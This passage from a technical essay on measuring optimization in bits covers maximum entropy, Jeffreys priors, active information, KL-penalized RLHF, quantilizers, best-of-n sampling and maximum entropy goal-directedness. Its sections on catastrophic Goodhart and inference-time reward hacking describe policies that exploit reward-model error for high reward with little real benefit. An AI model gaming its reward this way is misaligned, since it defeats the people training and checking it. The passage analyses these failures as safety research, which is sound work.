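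As Shackel had argued in 2007, chords have no natural measure, and there are infinitely many we could borrow. Some of the resulting distributions have entropies without any upper limit, and these all count as equally maximal. If they give different probabilities for a long chord, Bertrand's paradox returns. If they all give the same probability, Shackel and Rowbottom argue, it must be 1/2, since for any distribution that makes long chords more likely there is another that makes short ones more likely by the same amount. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for chords shorter than half the triangle's side, and 1/2 for chords between half the side and the whole side. Those two groups include all the short chords, so the probability of a short chord would be 1 instead of 1/2.

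This argument treats every borrowed measure as available at once. If we fix one background measure with a finite total, entropy has an upper limit and the new paradox doesn't arise. But Shackel and Rowbottom anticipate this, and reply that even if we found a reason to exclude the unlimited entropies, a uniform distribution over distances and one over endpoints would each have maximum entropy on its own terms. These give probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3, so our device would again get either 1 bit or 1.58 bits. They also doubt that we could identify the maximum entropy distribution over all the possibilities, because many of the integrals have no exact solution and we can't evaluate infinitely many of them numerically.

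Chechile also uses maximum entropy, but only after settling which variable is primary, which is the point in dispute. Jon Williamson, a philosopher who defends maximum entropy, isn't troubled by having more than one answer. Shackel and Rowbottom object that Jaynes wanted the principle to give everyone with the same information the same probabilities. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2024), Williamson still supports a generalized version of the principle. Several answers may be tolerable in a theory of belief, but two people who score the same device can't both report the number of bits unless they also report the background.

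### Taking the weighting from an experiment

Statisticians have another way to get a weighting that doesn't depend on the variable. Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946 that we look at how well an experiment could distinguish nearby values of an unknown quantity θ. If p(data|θ) is the probability of the data, the Fisher information is

I(θ) = the expected value of [d ln p(data|θ)/dθ]²,

and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ). If we describe θ by another variable φ, the derivative gains a factor of dθ/dφ, and so does the square root, apart from its sign. This is exactly how a density changes, so everyone gets the same distribution whichever variable they use.

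Suppose a machine makes only coins that land heads with probability θ of at least 0.9. For an experiment with a fixed number of tosses, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), and the machine scores 2.29 bits. A uniform distribution over θ would give 3.32 bits. If we instead plan to toss each coin until it first lands heads, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). This prior has an infinite total near θ = 0, so the score becomes infinite even though only the plan for testing the coins has changed.

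The cube factory has the same problem. If we measure the sides with a ruler whose typical error is the same at every length, the Jeffreys prior is uniform over sides and the machine scores 3.32 bits. If we weigh the cubes on a scale whose typical error is the same at every weight, the prior is uniform over volumes and the machine scores 1.88 bits. A scientist about to analyse data can sensibly choose a prior that suits the experiment, but it is less clear why a factory's achievement should depend on whether we measure its cubes with a ruler or a scale.

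José Bernardo's reference priors, from 1979, extend the idea. Bernardo chooses the prior under which we expect to learn the most from many repetitions of the experiment, measured by the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior. With one continuous unknown and a well-behaved model, this gives the Jeffreys prior. With several unknowns, the result can depend on which one we care about most. These priors weren't designed for scoring results, despite their name.

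### Active information

The mathematician William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks have applied a similar score to search. They start with the probability p that blind search, usually uniform random sampling, hits a target. They call −log₂ p the "endogenous information", which measures how hard the target is to hit. If a particular search succeeds with probability q, −log₂ q is the "exogenous information", the difficulty that remains. The difference, log₂(q/p), is the "active information". If blind search samples uniformly from eight states and another search finds the best one half the time, the endogenous information is 3 bits, the exogenous information is 1 bit and the active information is 2 bits. The active information of a search that always succeeds equals the target's bits of optimization.

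The measure comes from the intelligent design movement, which holds that living things show evidence of an intelligent designer. Biologists overwhelmingly reject its claims. Dembski was one of the movement's most influential contributors (Tellgren 2007, *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*). In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, Felsenstein (2009) quotes Dembski saying that an article he wrote with Marks is an argument for intelligent design because it argues that unguided evolution doesn't create information.

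That article criticizes Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program, which copies a string of letters with random errors and keeps the copy closest to a line from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, each chosen from 27, so by counting it scores 133 bits. The program finds the line quickly, so it has about 133 bits of active information. Dembski and Marks argue that this information must have come from somewhere, and that the programmer supplied it by building the target into the program.

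A uniform baseline isn't possible if the outcomes have no upper limit. *Generalized active information* (Díaz-Pachón and Marks, 2020) therefore uses maximum entropy distributions as baselines. It appeared in *BIO-Complexity*, a journal devoted to testing the claims of intelligent design. For non-negative whole numbers with an average of 1, the maximum entropy distribution is the one that halves at each step. Under that distribution, the agent that prefers large numbers scored 1,000 bits for printing 1,000. If the average is 10, the same agent scores 137.5 bits. The method gives a distribution where counting gave none, but somebody has to supply the average. Chen and Díaz-Pachón (2025), in *Conserved active information*, have since proposed a symmetric version that measures the net gain or loss over the whole search space. Some of their formal results still assume a uniform baseline.

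The mathematician Olle Häggström had already objected to such baselines in *Uniform distribution is a model assumption* (2007), a reply to Dembski and Marks. He criticized an argument based on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem. For evolution, this would mean treating every assignment of fitness to DNA sequences as equally likely. Changing one letter of an organism's DNA would then be no safer than replacing all of it at random. Real organisms often survive small changes, so the uniform distribution is a poor model of how fitness depends on DNA.

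Díaz-Pachón and Marks defend uniform baselines on finite spaces partly because they have the largest entropy. But that is true only if we have no constraints to impose and give every outcome the same background weight, which is what Häggström disputes. An analysis reported in *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009) makes the related point that scientists judge a model by how well it describes and predicts, not by how far it departs from uniformity.

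The arithmetic of active information doesn't depend on intelligent design. If q is much larger than p, the search does much better than the baseline. This is a reasonable way to compare search programs that face the same problem. But a large value for natural selection shows only that selection isn't uniform random sampling, and no evolutionary biologist claims that it is. To argue that 133 bits require a designer, someone would have to show that p describes what nature does without a designer.

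## Can the reference be what would have happened without the optimizer?

The dispute over active information was partly about whether blind sampling resembles anything that happens in nature. We can avoid it by choosing a reference that describes what actually happens when nobody optimizes. Yudkowsky's second reading of his own measure, as improbability "in the absence of optimization", requires such a reference, which we can call a default distribution.

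A default distribution is a claim about the world, so Bertrand's problem doesn't arise. Suppose the cube factory's machine runs for a month with nobody adjusting it, and 3% of its cubes have sides of at least 0.9. Those same cubes have volumes of at least 0.729, so 3% is also the share for volume. A machine that always makes cubes this large scores 5.06 bits whether we use side length or volume. We can test whether the volumes are uniform by measuring the cubes.

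### A robot that tidies a room

Matt MacDermott, lead author of the 2024 MEG paper, gave an example in a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a blog post that compares several ways to score optimization. A room is either tidy or untidy, and he thinks the probability that it will be tidy if he doesn't put his robot in it is 1/2048. The robot tidies the room, so it scores −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits.

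MacDermott was answering a commenter who worried that learning how an optimizer works makes its results less surprising, so that to someone who knew everything, nothing would count as an optimizer. He replied that the baseline stays fixed, because studying the robot changes only what we expect when it is in the room. Another commenter objected that only one course of events actually happens, so the alternative exists only in somebody's mind. MacDermott thought this objection would apply to every use of counterfactuals. He added that anyone who dislikes them can run a controlled experiment by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without it.

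We would have to repeat the experiment without the robot many times, because one run doesn't give us a probability. If the room stays untidy in 1,000 runs without the robot, we can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a tidy room is below about 0.3%, which supports a score of at least 8.4 bits. To support 11 bits, we would need about 6,100 runs without a success. For the 65.2 bits of a solved Rubik's cube, we would need about 10²⁰ such runs.

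We could fit a curve to the results we have and extend it to results we haven't seen, but the choice of variable matters again. Suppose an unattended machine makes cubes whose sides average about 0.5 and typically miss that by about 0.1. If we fit a bell curve to the sides, a side of at least 0.9 scores 14.9 bits. If we fit one to the logarithms of the sides, the same result scores 9.2 bits. We might not be able to tell from fifty test cubes which curve is better, because the two are similar near the middle.

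The repeated runs also have to differ. If the world were deterministic and we restored every detail of the room and the people in it, every run without the robot would end the same way, and the score would be either zero or infinite. The probability of 1/2048 therefore depends on which rooms and days we include. Choosing them is a much smaller decision than choosing a distribution from scratch, but the same robot will score higher in student houses than in hotels.

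### Removing the optimizer

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, noticed a problem with saying that eight states would be equally likely without a system. A complete description of a final state includes whether the system exists, so the states with probability 1/8 are worlds without the system, while the state it brings about is a world that contains it. To score the result, we have to decide which world without the system counts as "the same" as this one, and the system may have changed much else besides the thing we care about. Armstrong concluded that we need some coarse-graining, which means ignoring part of the description.

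For the robot this is easy, since we can ignore everything except whether the room is tidy. The formula uses only the default probability of everything at least as good as the result, so we just need an ordering that ranks worlds with and without the optimizer, and don't have to match them one by one. But this doesn't help when the ordering depends on facts about the system itself. If a program's ordering ranks every world in which it is running above every world in which it isn't, the program scores infinitely many bits as soon as somebody starts it, because the default probability of a world that good is zero.

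Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, raises a different problem, using an example from Yudkowsky. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, because you know the friend is trying to get there. One possible baseline has the friend turning at random at each junction. This differs from what you expect, so to construct it you have to forget the friend's purpose and keep everything else you know. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector". If so, we could use the measure to check a guess about where the agents are, but not to find them.

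This seems right, and it weakens one reason to use a default distribution, which was that a high score might reveal an optimizer we didn't know about. This limit matters less when we already know which machine we want to score.

To work out what would have happened without the optimizer, we have to decide what replaces it. Suppose a friend drives you somewhere and gets you there on time. The drive has ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one route is fast enough. A driver who chooses at random would succeed once in 59,049 attempts on average, so measured against that driver, the friend scores 15.8 bits. If the replacement is an ordinary local driver who arrives on time 95% of the time, the friend scores 0.07 bits. If nobody drives, the car never arrives and the score is infinite.

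Removing the optimizer may also change what the rest of the world does. If the owner of the messy room would have tidied it on three days out of four without the robot, the robot scores only 0.42 bits. If there are two robots and either would do the job alone, removing one makes almost no difference, so each scores about zero, although together they score 11 bits.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called finding the default distribution "the entire problem". Tacos are easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. We can give them a lower default probability in the desert, but to know how much lower, we have to know what makes them hard to get there, which is close to what we wanted to learn from the score. The commenter also disliked having a measure of something in the world depend on probabilities, because probabilities describe somebody's knowledge.

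Alex Altair, who has written several drafts on the theory of optimization, defended the measure in the same discussion. He reads it as an application of Bayesian reasoning that always presupposes a prior. On this reading, it measures how surprised you would be to find the state this far up the ordering if you believed there was no optimizer. He also distinguishes measuring optimization from defining it. On his definition, optimization happens when a system's state moves up an ordering. Bits measure how much optimization there is, just as length measures an object's size without defining "object".

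Altair suggested Kolmogorov complexity, which also underlies the prior over programs, as a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge. By this measure, an ice cube is simpler than the same amount of liquid water. He thought a system might be objectively optimized when its state becomes simpler, though he was still working on the mathematics. By that standard, a freezing pond is being optimized. We would also still have to choose a universal machine to define the complexity.

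The commenter is right that we have no general recipe for the default, but we can sometimes measure the default without one. We can find out how often a room gets tidied when the robot isn't there, even if we have no theory of why tidying is hard. Similarly, researchers in a drug trial can measure how many patients recover without the drug before anyone understands the disease.

### The same default, different scores

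Let's suppose that everybody agrees that the robot's room has a default probability of 1/2048 of being tidy. The score still isn't settled.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a way to take account of how much better one outcome is than another. It uses the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the result, rather than their share of the default probability, and counts each outcome's utility from the worst possible one. If an untidy room is worth 0 and a tidy one is worth 1, all the expected utility comes from tidy rooms, so the robot scores zero bits. Now add a third outcome that never happens, such as the room turning into lava, and give it a utility of −1. The robot's score becomes 10 bits. With a utility of −1,000 for lava, it is almost exactly 11. The post rejects this measure because it is sensitive to the worst outcome, but wrongly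 claims that an imaginary disaster can make the score arbitrarily low. Under the formula it gives, worse disasters raise the score towards the ordinary number of bits.

The post also examines John Wentworth's idea of turning a utility function u into a probability distribution proportional to 2^u(x). Maximizing expected utility then means minimizing the expected number of bits needed to encode the outcome under that distribution. But the number of bits by which one action beats another is the difference in their expected utilities, so it doesn't depend on the default distribution, and doubling all the utilities doubles it.

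A sequel from August 2023 sets out five conditions for a measure. It should change continuously, ignore the scale and zero point of the utility function, rise with expected utility, be zero when expected utility equals its default value, and average over outcomes. The sequel proves that any such measure is just expected utility with a chosen scale and its zero point at the default, so a more informative measure has to give up one of these conditions.

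Scott Garrabrant's proposal, described in the same post, gives up averaging. It starts with a measure of disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from its default, without regard to whether the change is good. The amount of optimization is the least disturbance that could have achieved an expected utility at least as high. Disturbance that doesn't help earns nothing. If p is the default distribution and pₐ is the distribution that the optimizer achieves, the score is

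the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with at least as much expected utility as pₐ.

When the optimizer makes things worse, the score is minus the least disturbance needed to get back to the default level of expected utility.

The score depends heavily on the order of the two distributions. With the default first, a robot that always succeeds scores infinitely many bits, because an untidy room has positive probability under the default and zero probability with the robot. If we swap the arguments and minimize D(p′‖p), the same robot scores 11 bits.

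| Chance of a tidy room | Average bits | Default first | Default second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2048 (no robot) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 0.99 | 4.50 |
| 99% | 10.89 | 6.63 | 10.81 |
| 99.99% | 11.00 | 13.28 | 11.00 |
| 100% | 11 | infinite | 11 |

With the default first, the score mostly reflects how rarely the robot fails. If a tidy room were a billion times less likely by default, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would still score about 6.6 bits. With the default second, the same change would raise the robot's score by 29.6 bits. Putting the default second therefore seems closer to Yudkowsky's idea of hitting a small target.

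The two orders also have different solutions when there are more than two outcomes. With the default second, the least disturbing distribution is proportional to p(x)e^(λu(x)), the exponential form that maximum entropy gives when p is the background. This makes every good outcome a little more likely instead of putting all the probability on one outcome.

In the run-down system, an optimizer that always reaches X6 scores 6 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. If each state's utility is its number, an optimizer can get the same expected utility with only 4.47 bits by reaching X7 about 57% of the time, X6 about 17% of the time, and lower states the rest of the time. But if X7 is worth 1,000 instead of 7, the default already has an expected utility of 8.75, and an optimizer that guarantees X6 lowers it to 6. Yudkowsky's measure still gives that optimizer 6 bits, because the default distribution and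 the ordering of the states haven't changed.

### An earlier model as the default

Language models have an unusually well-defined default. A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. Developers often train such a model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so that its responses score highly on a reward model, a program that has learned from human judgments to rate text. The reference is the model before this training. We can sample from it as often as we like and calculate the probability of any response. The models before and after training also produce the same kind of outcome, so we don't have to match worlds that contain the optimizer with worlds that don't.

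We still have to choose which earlier model to use as the reference. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred after a first round of training, and no other response is as good. A final model that always gives this response scores 19.9 bits relative to the original model but 6.6 bits relative to the intermediate one. The original model has also learned from a huge amount of human writing, so neither reference is free of intelligence.

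Researchers mostly use this reference to limit optimization rather than to award points for it. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the earlier model, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text. The best policy under this penalty gives a response y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the earlier model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This is the same exponential reweighting that we got from Garrabrant's measure with the default second.

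### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit optimization, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper, which she wrote for a 2016 workshop. She worried that an agent that maximizes expected utility will find strange strategies if its utility function leaves out something people care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer instead ranks the possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of some distribution γ, which might describe how likely a human is to take each action.

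Every action that a 0.1-quantilizer takes scores at least log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.32 bits, relative to γ. If we can cut off the top tenth of γ exactly, the KL divergence of the quantilizer's action distribution from γ is exactly log₂ 10 bits.

Taylor proved that a q-quantilizer has at most 1/q times the expected harm of γ, because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. If a human causes a disaster once in a million actions, a 0.01-quantilizer based on that human causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if we don't know which actions are disastrous. Taylor also showed that no other strategy that keeps expected harm this low can be relied on to do better.

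The bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative. *When to use quantilization* describes the original setting as one where everything missing from the agent's stated utility can only make an action worse. Without that assumption, the bound can fail. Suppose half of γ's actions do one unit of unnoticed harm and the other half do one unit of unnoticed good. The expected cost under γ is zero, so the bound for the top tenth, which is ten times that cost, is also zero, but the top tenth might consist entirely of harmful actions.

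How safe a quantilizer is depends on γ. If γ describes careful people, a factor of 100 may be tolerable. If γ is uniform over all the commands a robot's motors could receive, there is no reason to think it is safe to begin with. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The bound weakens with each choice, and after ten separate choices from the top tenth, a sequence of actions can be 10¹⁰ times as likely as under γ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, which is very likely safe. It then asks how we could estimate the expected harm, or decide how much risk to accept.

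A KL penalty gives weaker protection than a quantilizer because it limits the average log ratio between two distributions, while a quantilizer limits the largest one. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* treats the average and the maximum as members of one family of divergences. Suppose a disaster has a default probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses from the top half has a KL divergence of 1 bit and can at most double that probability, but another policy with the same KL divergence could raise it to almost 7%.

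*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a limit on the largest ratio to reduce the risk that language models reproduce copyrighted text. As the system writes, it tracks its total departure from a safe reference model and keeps that total within a fixed budget. If the budget is K nats, no text can be more than e^K times as likely as it is under the safe model.

### Choosing the best of n samples

The simplest way to improve on an earlier model is best-of-n sampling, in which we generate n responses and keep the one with the highest reward. This method lets us exactly compare two ways of counting bits.

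To calculate the bits of optimization, suppose the rewards are continuous, so that ties don't occur. The default probability of doing at least as well as a random sample is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has the smallest of n such probabilities, and the average of minus its natural logarithm is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats. For n = 16, this is 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits.

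The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the earlier model is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 2.65 bits for n = 16. For n = 1, the average score is 1.44 bits and the KL divergence is zero. A single sample involves no optimization, but half of all samples are better than average, and the score counts this luck as optimization. The difference between the two measures grows slowly with n and never exceeds 2.28 bits.

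| Method | Average bits | KL divergence | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1.44 | 0 | 1 |
| Best of 16 | 4.88 | 2.65 bits | 16 |
| Top sixteenth (quantilizer) | 5.44 | 4 bits | 16 |

Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely as the earlier model did, so it satisfies the same kind of bound on expected harm as a quantilizer. When both have the same maximum probability ratio relative to the earlier model, the quantilizer chooses higher-ranked responses on average, as we would expect from Taylor's optimality result, but it has a higher KL divergence.

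Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers had treated as always exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which is better. The KL divergence can't exceed 1 bit however many samples we take, but the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate if every response is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples. That is often a reasonable assumption for long texts, but not for one-word answers.

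The order of the arguments matters here too. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of n − 1 − ln n nats when the earlier model comes first. For n = 16 this is 17.6 bits, more than six times the limit for the other order.

Best-of-n sampling comes close to the exponentially reweighted policy, which gets the most reward for a given KL divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random and comes closer still. Sampling from the exact policy is impractical because it requires summing over every possible continuation of the text.

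### When a small divergence allows a large error

Suppose the reward is the sum of what we want, V, and an error, X. A KL penalty is meant to stop the trained model from pursuing the error. Whether it works depends on how often the earlier model produces responses with extremely large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

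For instance, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. We change the model so that it produces an error above t with probability 10/t, and otherwise leave it alone. This raises the average error by about 15 whatever t is, because as t grows the errors become rarer but larger. But the KL divergence shrinks, from 0.22 bits when t is 1,000 to 0.0004 bits when t is a million. So we can increase the average reward by 15, or by any other amount, with as little KL divergence as we like. If the error instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.22 bits could raise its average by at most 0.55.

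Such a policy earns a very high reward but is no more useful than the earlier model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. But they also proved that if V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough makes the average of V as large as we like.

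The problem remains when optimization is measured in bits. Kwa and colleagues also considered choosing at random among outcomes whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects almost entirely for error, and the average of V returns to its default value. A quantilizer with a fixed q still has its bound on harm, but that bound doesn't guarantee any benefit.

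Kwa and colleagues tested two small open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly bell-shaped, though one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards under the larger model. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 19 bits of KL divergence and added only about 0.02 reward. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. However, the models were small even for 2024, and the reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of V, which Kwa and colleagues doubt.

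Training might not find the catastrophic policies even when they exist, because other policies also score highly. Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training was more likely to let the KL divergence grow. But they cite 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues in which performance by the true standard started to fall once the divergence became too large.

Later work has mostly looked for a better limit than KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes a proof that best-of-n sampling suffers from overoptimization when n is large and the reward model has a fixed error, and a proposed remedy that uses the χ² divergence. This divergence is the average probability ratio under the new policy, minus 1. Because it uses the ratio instead of its logarithm, it grows much more when rare outcomes become common. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, the χ² divergence is about 100,000 when t is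 1,000 and about 100 million when t is a million, so it rises while the KL divergence falls. By a standard inequality, the square of the rise in the average error is at most the χ² divergence times the variance of the error under the earlier model. This bound requires the error to have a finite variance, but not a light tail.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) extends the same idea from language models to robot control. It studies planners that simulate many possible movements and favour those with the highest learned reward. One common planning method has a built-in KL penalty. The paper tightens an earlier χ² bound and uses it to derive a check that the planner can compute from its own weights while running, including a threshold below which it shouldn't search.

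Limiting the largest ratio also helps. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a class of heavy-tailed rewards, because the reward can grow only as a power of ln n. That class excludes tails as heavy as 1/t³, but even with those tails, best-of-16 can multiply the default average error by at most 16, because it makes no response more than 16 times as likely.

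*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead changes the selection rule to choose pessimistically when the reward may be unreliable. It also gives an upper limit for any selection rule. If the true quality of the earlier model's responses follows a bell curve, picking one of n samples can raise average quality by at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, which is 2.35 for 16 samples and only 3.72 for 1,000.

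## How does maximum entropy goal-directedness choose its reference?

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling start from a reference that describes how something really behaves, such as an earlier model or a careful person. MEG scores an agent against a reference that picks every action uniformly at random, which few real agents resemble. MacDermott et al. also use maximum entropy to work out what an imperfect agent with a given goal would do.

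### Goals as a way to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. If we suppose a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so we do better with Newton's laws. For a program that plays Go well, a list of its weights is long and looks arbitrary, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule it follows and the goal we might ascribe are about equally simple.

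Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how goal-directed a policy is towards a utility function by how well we can predict the policy's actions if we assume that it optimizes that function. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" that would let us measure both in an AI system.

### A causal model with a decision in it

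Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares. A piece of cheese lies to the left or to the right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves one way, and gets the cheese or doesn't.

We can describe this with three variables: the cheese's position S, the mouse's move D, and the result T. A causal Bayesian network has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and gives the probabilities of each variable for every combination of values of its direct causes. Here S affects D, and both affect T. We can also use the network to calculate the results of interventions, such as forcing the mouse to go left.

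To ask whether the mouse wants the cheese, we treat D as a decision variable and add a utility variable, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. This gives us a causal influence diagram, which doesn't specify the probabilities of D. A policy specifies them, so we can compare the mouse's actual policy with others it might have followed.

The utility variable is a hypothesis about the mouse rather than an extra part of the world. An earlier algorithm by Zachary Kenton and colleagues assumed that the model already contained the agent's utilities. It also required someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and could find an agent in the mouse example only with those labels. MacDermott et al. designed MEG to work without the labels.

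### The definition in steps

For each expected utility that some policy could attain, we find the maximum entropy policy, which is the most random policy that attains it. This gives us a model of the mouse at every level of competence, so a policy doesn't have to be optimal to count as goal-directed.

We then choose the model that best predicts the observed policy π, judging each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the actions that π takes. Finally, we subtract the same average for uniformly random action:

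MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log 1/n ) ],

where π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the decisions.

Jaynes's principle supports using maximum entropy policies as the models. If we assume only how well an agent does by some utility function, the most random policy with that expected utility assumes the least beyond that. Using uniformly random action as the zero point is a separate choice. We could keep the same models and measure them against an ordinary mouse's habits instead, but the score could then be negative, because those habits might predict the observed behaviour better than any of the models. Uniform action avoids this because it is one of the models.

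### The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time

With a single decision, the maximum entropy policies have the exponential form we found for the loaded die. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more reliably.

Suppose the observed mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (MacDermott et al. label the matching model with 0.8, which is the probability, not the expected utility.) A model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

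e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)).

This equals 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random action, the average is ln(1/2) = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

In this example the model matches the mouse exactly, so MEG is just the KL divergence of the mouse's policy from the uniform one. In general we have to subtract the divergence from the best model:

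MEG(π) = D(π‖uniform) − D(π‖best model).

For example, a mouse that always goes right is as far from random as possible, with a divergence of 0.69 nats from uniform. But it gets the cheese only half the time, and no model that treats it as seeking the cheese predicts its moves better than chance, so its MEG is zero. Another mouse always succeeds when the cheese is on the right but only 60% of the time when it is on the left. Its divergence from uniform is 0.36 nats, but its MEG is 0.19, the same as for any mouse that succeeds 80% of the time overall.

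This equality follows from a general property of MEG. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the current state before each action, and that state is enough to predict what the action will lead to. In this setting, MEG for a known utility function depends on the policy only through its expected utility. It is the smallest KL divergence from random action among all policies that do equally well. For policies that do better than random, this is Garrabrant's measure with the default second, except that it considers only what some policy could bring about and takes random action as the default.

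### Actions instead of outcomes

MEG measures how improbable the agent's actions are under the reference, not how improbable their results are. Suppose a mouse can press two buttons. One gives a prize one time in a thousand, and the other never does. Random pressing wins a prize with probability 1/2000, so a mouse that wins one scores 10.97 bits of optimization when measured by results, whether it chose the right button deliberately or by luck. A mouse that always presses the right button has a MEG of 1 bit whether or not it ever wins, and a mouse that presses at random has a MEG of zero even if it wins.

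The two measures can also agree. The friend who found the one fast route through ten junctions, with three choices at each, scored 15.8 bits against a random driver. If the friend always takes that route, MEG is 10 ln 3 = 10.99 nats, which is the same amount. But MEG can't use a reference like the ordinary local driver.

### What the definition guarantees

Multiplying every utility by a constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change MEG. The same policies remain the most random ones at their level of success, so the set of models stays the same.

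An older method, which Brian Ziebart developed for inverse reinforcement learning (inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour), lacks this property because it amounts to fixing β at 1. With the mouse's original utilities, the model predicts that the mouse gets the cheese 88% of the time. If we double the utilities, the prediction rises to 98%, although the goal is the same. MacDermott et al. report predictive accuracies of −0.13 and −0.018 for the two versions, but those figures fit a mouse that always succeeds. For a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, I get −0.53 and −0.82. Random action gives −0.69, so doubling the utilities would make this mouse look less goal-directed than a random one. MEG avoids the problem by halving β when the utilities double.

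Unlike bits of optimization, MEG still depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Suppose an agent with three actions always takes the second best. This counts as 0.58 bits of optimization, because two of the three actions are at least as good as the one it takes. If the actions are worth 0, 1 and 2, choosing at random gives the same expected utility, so the agent's MEG is zero. If they are worth 0, 10 and 11, its MEG is 0.35 bits.

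With n actions at each decision, MEG lies between zero and log n per decision. It can't be negative because the uniform policy is always among the models, and it can't exceed log n because no model can give an action a probability above 1. An agent reaches the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, so ten perfect choices by the mouse give an MEG of 6.9 nats. MacDermott et al. interpret this growth as more evidence, because a larger problem gives us more chances to tell a goal-directed agent from a random one.

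An agent that follows the single worst policy also reaches the maximum, because the constant that multiplies the utilities may be negative, which turns a goal into its opposite. A mouse that finds the cheese only 20% of the time therefore gets the same 0.19 nats as the 80% mouse, with β = −log 2. This makes sense if we want to know how unlikely it is that the mouse's relation to the cheese is an accident. The original bit score is zero for an agent that always gets the worst outcome. MacDermott et al. note that we could make maximum entropy goal-directedness negative for any policy that does worse than random.

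MEG is also zero when the agent can't affect its utility, since every policy then has the same expected utility and the uniform policy is the only model left. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find this unsatisfying. They argue that if there is no cheese, every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards it, and zero is the largest possible value as well as the smallest. They also imagine a mouse near a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes, and say the answer might depend on how we formalize the example. I don't think it does if every move leads to the same utility, because the definition then gives zero whichever arrows we draw. The formalization would matter if the mouse had a different goal that depended on when it fell in.

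### Several decisions in a row

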